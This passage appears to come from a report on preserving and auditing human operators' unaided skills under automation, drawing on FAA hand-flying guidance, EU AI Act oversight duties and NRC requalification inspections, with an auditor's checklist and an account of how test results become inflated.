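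The Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is guidance without legal force, advises airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, sometimes for the whole departure or arrival, and with different combinations of aids switched off. It also advises airlines to evaluate pilots' manual flying regularly and to avoid quotas for hand-flying, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. Ebbatson's correlation between recent practice and airspeed control doesn't show how much practice is enough, so it would not justify a particular quota.

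The same guidance warns that many of the exercises pilots have to fly by hand are so familiar that they may not measure skill outside those exercises. It recommends adding unexpected scenarios, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control. This is good advice for any operator test. However, the guidance came six years after auditors found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand, and it doesn't require airlines to keep count.

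According to Gan and Gan, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not say how those people should stay competent while AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without it.

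Neither article applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could adapt three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people need to detect, not on a number of hours. An organisation preparing for Article 26 could start with their proposal.

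### Questions for an auditor

An auditor has to examine the tests as well as the results, because a badly designed test can produce a reassuring score. The NRC's inspection procedure, *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), is a useful model. Every two years, inspectors watch part of an annual operating test and review at least one full written examination, ten individual tasks and four simulator scenarios. They also consider whether they agree with the plant's decisions about who passed.

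Inspectors mark a written question as flawed if it is much too easy or hard, has no correct answer or more than one, or only requires the operator to look something up. A multiple-choice question is also flawed if its wording gives away the answer or if two or more wrong choices are implausible. If more than 20% of the questions are flawed, inspectors review a second version of the examination. In each set of individual tasks, at least 40% should require the operator to depart from the usual steps. Each scenario needs at least five malfunctions.

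If more than 20% of operators or crews fail their examinations, the NRC treats the result as a performance deficiency, and a failure rate of 50% or more can lead to a fuller inspection of the training. These limits give plants a reason to make the examinations easy, so the checks on difficulty are essential.

An auditor at the invented plant could ask:

1. Which failures do you rely on operators to handle, and who last checked that list against the current software? (If the plant has written Bloomfield's Understanding Basis, the answer should be there.)
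2. How many operators do you have, how many took the test, and why did the others miss it?
3. How did each shift do on each high-priority item?
4. Which scenarios has nobody failed in the past three years?
5. Who knew the questions or the date in advance?
6. Which results come from operators working without the automation, and exactly what did you switch off?
7. Do two examiners agree on the same answers, including old ones that they mark again?
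8. After the last failure, what did you think the cause was, and which follow-up test confirmed it?
9. When an operator made a mistake and you decided against extra training, why?
10. If the controller failed tonight, how long would it take for help to arrive, and when did you last check?

The ninth question comes from an instruction in the inspection procedure to include such cases in the review. The auditor should also choose two operators and a scenario herself, then watch the test. If her results are much worse than the plant's, she has reason to distrust its other scores.

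### How monitoring fails

Operators may learn the questions in advance. An operator who knows the answers to 60% of the material and has seen half of the exam will get that half right, plus 60% of the rest, and score 80%. Leaks are a particular risk when groups take the test in different weeks. The NRC's procedure therefore allows fewer than half of a later group's questions to repeat earlier ones from the same round. The plant must also stop operators who have taken a practical test from describing it to those who have not.

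An auditor should suspect that questions have leaked if later groups do better than earlier ones only on the repeated questions. Retests need new material too. The NRC expects a repeated task to change enough that the operator has to act differently, so the operator can't pass just by memorising the correction from the first attempt.

Test writers may know the answers too. The NRC's inspectors check that operators are not examined on test items they wrote, tried out or ran. Deciding who has inside knowledge can be difficult. The NRC gives the example, in a set of questions and answers, of an instructor who has submitted ten questions. He does not count as having examination information if the questions go into a general bank and he doesn't know whether they fit the examination plan, but he should sign the security agreement if he submits them expecting the examiners to use them as new questions.

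Testing only volunteers also inflates results, because operators who doubt their knowledge have a reason not to volunteer. Suppose 12 of the invented plant's 20 operators volunteer and 11 pass, a rate of 92%. Depending on how the other eight would have done, the rate for all 20 could be from 55% to 95%. The NRC's inspectors therefore compare the number of licensed operators with the number tested and ask about anyone missing.

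Managers find it harder to notice when scenarios are too easy, because high scores look like good news. If every simulated storm at the invented plant uses water that can neutralise plenty of acid, operators could pass for years without understanding the acid problem. The auditor should ask to see the scenarios as well as the scores, and check that each high-priority item on the knowledge list appears in at least one scenario.

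An average can hide the fact that no one on a particular shift can cope. For example, the plant might have put its 20 operators into five fixed teams of four, with these results on the acid problem.

| Team | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who passed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The overall pass rate of 75% looks acceptable, but nobody understands the acid problem when team 5 is on duty. The NRC's procedure helps by calculating separate failure rates for individuals and crews, but one failed crew out of five is exactly 20% and would not exceed the limit. The managers at the invented plant should set a minimum for every shift so that a strong team cannot make up for a weak one.

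Punishing operators for failing drills gives them a reason to hide what managers need to know. If they lose pay when they fail, they may warn each other about upcoming drills, and they will be less willing to report that a real alarm confused them. Reported mistakes may then fall while unannounced tests find as many problems as before. An operator who fails a high-priority item may need to work under supervision, but the plant can keep paying him normally and let him work unsupervised again when he passes a new case.

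The plant can still discipline people who deliberately share answers, but it should make accidental leaks easy to report. The US rule on examination integrity covers any activity, intentional or not, that affects the fairness of a test or would have done so if nobody had noticed it. An operator who sees a scenario left on a printer should therefore be able to report it without admitting to cheating, and the examiner can replace it before anyone takes the test.
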